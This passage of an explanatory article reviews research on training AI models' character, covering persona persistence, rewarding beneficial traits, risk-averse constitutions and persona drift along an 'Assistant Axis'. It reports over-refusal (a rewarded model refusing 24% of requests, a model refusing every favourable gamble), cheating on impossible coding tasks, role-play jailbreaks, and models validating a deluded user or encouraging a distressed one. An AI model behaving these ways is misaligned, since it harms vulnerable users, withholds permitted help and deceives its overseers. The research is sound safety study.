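In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and a trained model then responded when the user said "Tell me more". The generic first answer can lead the trained model to continue in the same style. The table shows how well the classifier could still identify the persona, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

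| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With reflections and self-conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second version also had more training, so the content of the reflections may not explain the whole gain. If the content explains much of the gain, this is partly evidence that training a model on descriptions of itself can shape its character. A biography of the model describes its character, much like the documents Anthropic wrote about Claude. The main difference is that the model wrote the biography itself.

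These tests mostly measure how firmly a model keeps a way of talking. The researchers describe the training as changing manner more than content. In their main example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all decline, each in its own style. Knowing that a model stays sarcastic under pressure doesn't help much in predicting whether it would blackmail someone if it had the chance.

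### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI's study of beneficial traits comes closer to testing behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues generated conversations that each call for one of 15 traits in one of 12 fields, such as health, law or engineering. The traits include truthfulness, corrigibility, fairness and planning for what could go wrong.

In one conversation, a warehouse manager has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter. This requires updating the robots' software while most of them are working. A good answer looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few robots on their chargers and explains how to reverse it. Each conversation comes with criteria like these, which determine the reward.

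The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary data alone. The model rewarded for beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and usefulness in health, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

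Good conduct also spread to fields outside the training. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When they left out health and science instead, the model still improved on health tests.

The choice of reward made a large difference. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Encountering the dilemmas was therefore not enough to produce a significant improvement in this experiment, although OpenAI's researchers had suggested that Geodesic's documents might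 help by making certain dilemmas more salient.

Scores on the alignment tests were only weakly correlated, averaging about 0.11 between two tests across a range of OpenAI models. Hartshorne and May found a higher correlation, 0.23, between different tests of children's honesty, though the comparison is loose because the first figure describes differences between models and the second describes differences between children. The weak correlation makes improvement on 44 of the alignment tests much more impressive than it would be if they all measured nearly the same thing.

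Some of the improvement came from the rewarded model refusing more often. It refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On questions that both models answered, the rewarded model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. But the average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 tests drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, so tests written by researchers may overstate how much users would notice.

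### Bad instructions and harmful finetuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to talk the model out of its good conduct. The table shows average scores on five health and mental health tests, where higher is better.

| Instruction before the conversation | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Beneficial traits rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give inaccurate medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
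| Give unacceptable mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The rewarded model resisted the harmful instructions much better than the baseline did but responded to the helpful one about as much. A developer would want this combination, because a model that ignored every instruction would be useless. However, the model was trained on health conversations, so the test doesn't show that it would resist harmful instructions equally well in other fields.

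The researchers then finetuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while the score of a model without the reward training fell by 0.36. Geodesic's documents had given no meaningful protection against this kind of finetuning.

That contrast is weaker evidence for reward over reading than it seems. OpenAI's comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general. Geodesic's models also had much less training, and the two teams used different tests.

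### How much practice a trait needs

Both studies mostly report how well a trait worked after a fixed amount of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also measured this during training. They chose risk aversion because a risk-averse AI with bad goals might accept a small, certain payment for cooperating rather than take the risks of rebelling.

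They wanted a precise degree of caution, which they defined by the utility of gaining x dollars:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average utility is −(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5), or about −0.684. A guaranteed $38 has the same utility, so the agent should take a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip. But it should also turn down a guaranteed $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

The researchers wrote 12 versions of a constitution that describes such an agent. In training, a model answers open-ended questions about risky decisions. A frozen copy of the model, given the constitution, calculates the probability it would have assigned to each token of the answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Because the model trains on its own answers, nobody has to supply correct ones.

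The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. With its best constitution, Gemma-4-12B chose the suitably cautious option 10% of the time before training, 20% after training on 4 million tokens of its own answers, and 83% after 8 million. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, rose from 44% to 59% within a million tokens, then fell to 54%.

In all four models, statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse, although they helped in Baines and colleagues' trading world.

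### Side effects of a trained trait

Risk-averse models also became more likely to prefer a small reward soon to a larger one later, although no trait in their constitutions concerns the timing of rewards. The table shows how often each model preferred the short-term reward in multiple-choice questions. The middle column is the average for the 12 risk-averse constitutions, and the last column is for a constitution about a person who looks after a small town's mineral collection.

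| Model | Before training | After risk-averse training | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

In the Qwen models, roughly half or more of the increase also appeared after training on the mineral collector, so that part may come from this kind of training rather than from risk aversion. In the Gemma models, nearly all of the increase seems to come from the risk-averse character. Perhaps a character who is content with modest, reliable pay also seems like someone who would take the money today.

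Gemma-4-31B had a more serious problem. With its best constitution, it chose the suitably cautious option 91% of the time in the standard money questions. But on 64 new questions where the gamble was worth taking, it never gambled, although the original model always had. When asked how much of a budget to put into a favourable gamble, it typically answered zero, with no calculation. Its constitution had described it as "risk-averse, not timid" and included an instruction to write out the calculation before choosing.

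The model had learned to avoid gambles instead of weighing them, much as Gemini learned to ask for clarification even when a question was clear. A model that practises a trait therefore may not learn when to apply it.

Dhoot and colleagues compared their method with training on worked answers to questions like those in the test. When they changed the test's format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task, the best character-trained versions of both Qwen models did much better than the versions trained on worked answers. For the Gemma models, training on worked answers did as well or better, so how well a trait generalises depends on the model as well as the method.

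### How a character drifts in conversation

A model that usually behaves well can still lose its character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its internal activations. They then subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the ordinary Assistant to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely it is acting as its usual Assistant.

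The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with programming or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to trick them.

In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was developing a new kind of mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind.

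Across many roles, a model's distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a later harmful request. Models close to the Assistant very rarely did so. A model that has moved away is not always harmful, though. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well on its own, although the word "drift" suggests that a character wears away gradually. Practical questions could also bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen had accepted the role of a broker in illegal information and was answering unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, it refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

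Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift without further training. At several layers of the model, they set a minimum position along the axis and adjusted any activation that fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula moves an activation at position 2 by 3 units towards the Assistant and leaves one at position 6 unchanged. Applying this minimum reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' general ability.

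The researchers conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. Their users were simulated. None of the three models was among the most capable or used written reasoning, so newer models may drift less. Character training may also reduce drift. Maiya and colleagues' models kept their personas after a single generic answer, but that is a much easier test than a long conversation with a distressed user.

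### Whether practice works better than reading

None of these four studies trained one copy of a model on stories and another through practice or reward, so they cannot settle the question directly. The indirect evidence suggests that good conduct spreads more widely when it is trained through reward. OpenAI's rewards improved conduct on tests very different from the training conversations, but when OpenAI tested Geodesic's documents, it found reliable effects only on similar questions.

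The case for practice without such a reward is less clear. Maiya and colleagues showed that it can firmly set a model's tone, and Dhoot and colleagues showed that it can substantially change a model's choices. But Dhoot and colleagues also produced a model that refused every good bet in a new format, which fits Aristotle's warning that practice can form bad habits too.

Timing also favours reward in these comparisons. A model is trained on stories early, and whatever it learns from them has to last through all the training that follows. OpenAI measured the effect of its rewards at the end of the same training run, and its only test of later training was the finetuning on bad advice. Nobody in these studies rewarded good traits first and then gave the model a lot of unrelated reinforcement learning.

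Training on stories and rewarding good conduct may also work better together than either does alone. A model can be rewarded only for conduct it sometimes produces, and stories could make good conduct more common at the start. Anthropic's models kept the advantage they gained from constitutional documents through reinforcement learning, which fits this idea. To test it, a developer could train four copies of one model for the same total amount: one on stories, one through rewarded practice, one on both, and one on neither. The developer could then put all four through the same unrelated reinforcement learning before testing them in the blackmail scenario and a long conversation with a distressed user.
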